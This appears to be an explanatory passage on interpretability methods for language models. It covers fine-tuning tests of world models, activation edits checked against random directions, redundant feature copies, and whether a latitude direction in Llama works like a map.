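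In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and others test what a trained model carries over to new tasks. They repeatedly fine-tune it on small artificial datasets whose labels depend only on the state of some assumed world, then examine how it labels new inputs. If the model has learned to organise its inputs by that state, it should give the same label to two different sequences of Othello moves that lead to the same board.

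The tested models could do very well on their original task without generalising in this way. For example, models that had learned to predict planetary orbits did not apply Newton's mechanics to new physics tasks. This test comes closer to how people use large models. However, the extra training changes the model, so a failure does not prove that the original model never used the state.

### What an edit leaves open

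An edit may create an activation that no text would produce. The output could then change because the later layers receive something unfamiliar, not because they use the fact. One useful check is to compare the edits with random ones of the same size. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues' edits succeeded 56% of the time on average, compared with 0.14% for random directions. Another check is whether the output still makes sense. In the truthfulness experiment, every edited answer was still "True" or "False", and removing the shared features reduced the activation's length by only 5.7% on average. But even a small edit can create an impossible combination, such as the latitude of Oslo with everything else about Lagos.

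If an edit has no effect, the model may be using another copy of the fact. Suppose h₁ records exactly whether a beaker is full and h₂ records the same thing with some noise. A probe fitted without a penalty will give all its weight to h₁, because h₁ alone allows perfect predictions. If the later layers read only h₂, editing the activation along the probe's direction won't change the model's output, even though the model uses the beaker's state. Similarly, a researcher who had edited only one layer of the Othello model might have wrongly concluded that it doesn't use the board state.

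The repeated removal used by Elazar and colleagues also removes any extra copies that a linear probe can read in the edited activations. But the more a researcher removes, the more likely other facts are to be removed too. For example, removing the country from Llama-2's activations also removed nearly everything the standard probe could read about latitude. If a model then gave worse answers about the weather in a city, the cause could be the missing country, the missing latitude or something else that varies with them.

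A successful edit shows that a direction influences the output, but the direction may influence only one kind of answer. The critics of the city maps asked whether a language model uses the positions to work anything out. To test this, a researcher could shift the activation for Lagos northwards along the latitude direction, then ask for the city's latitude, its weather in January, its distance from Cairo and which of two other cities is closer. If only the stated latitude changed, the direction would control little more than answers about latitude. If all the answers changed to fit the same new position, they would be much stronger evidence that the model uses a map, at least for these questions.
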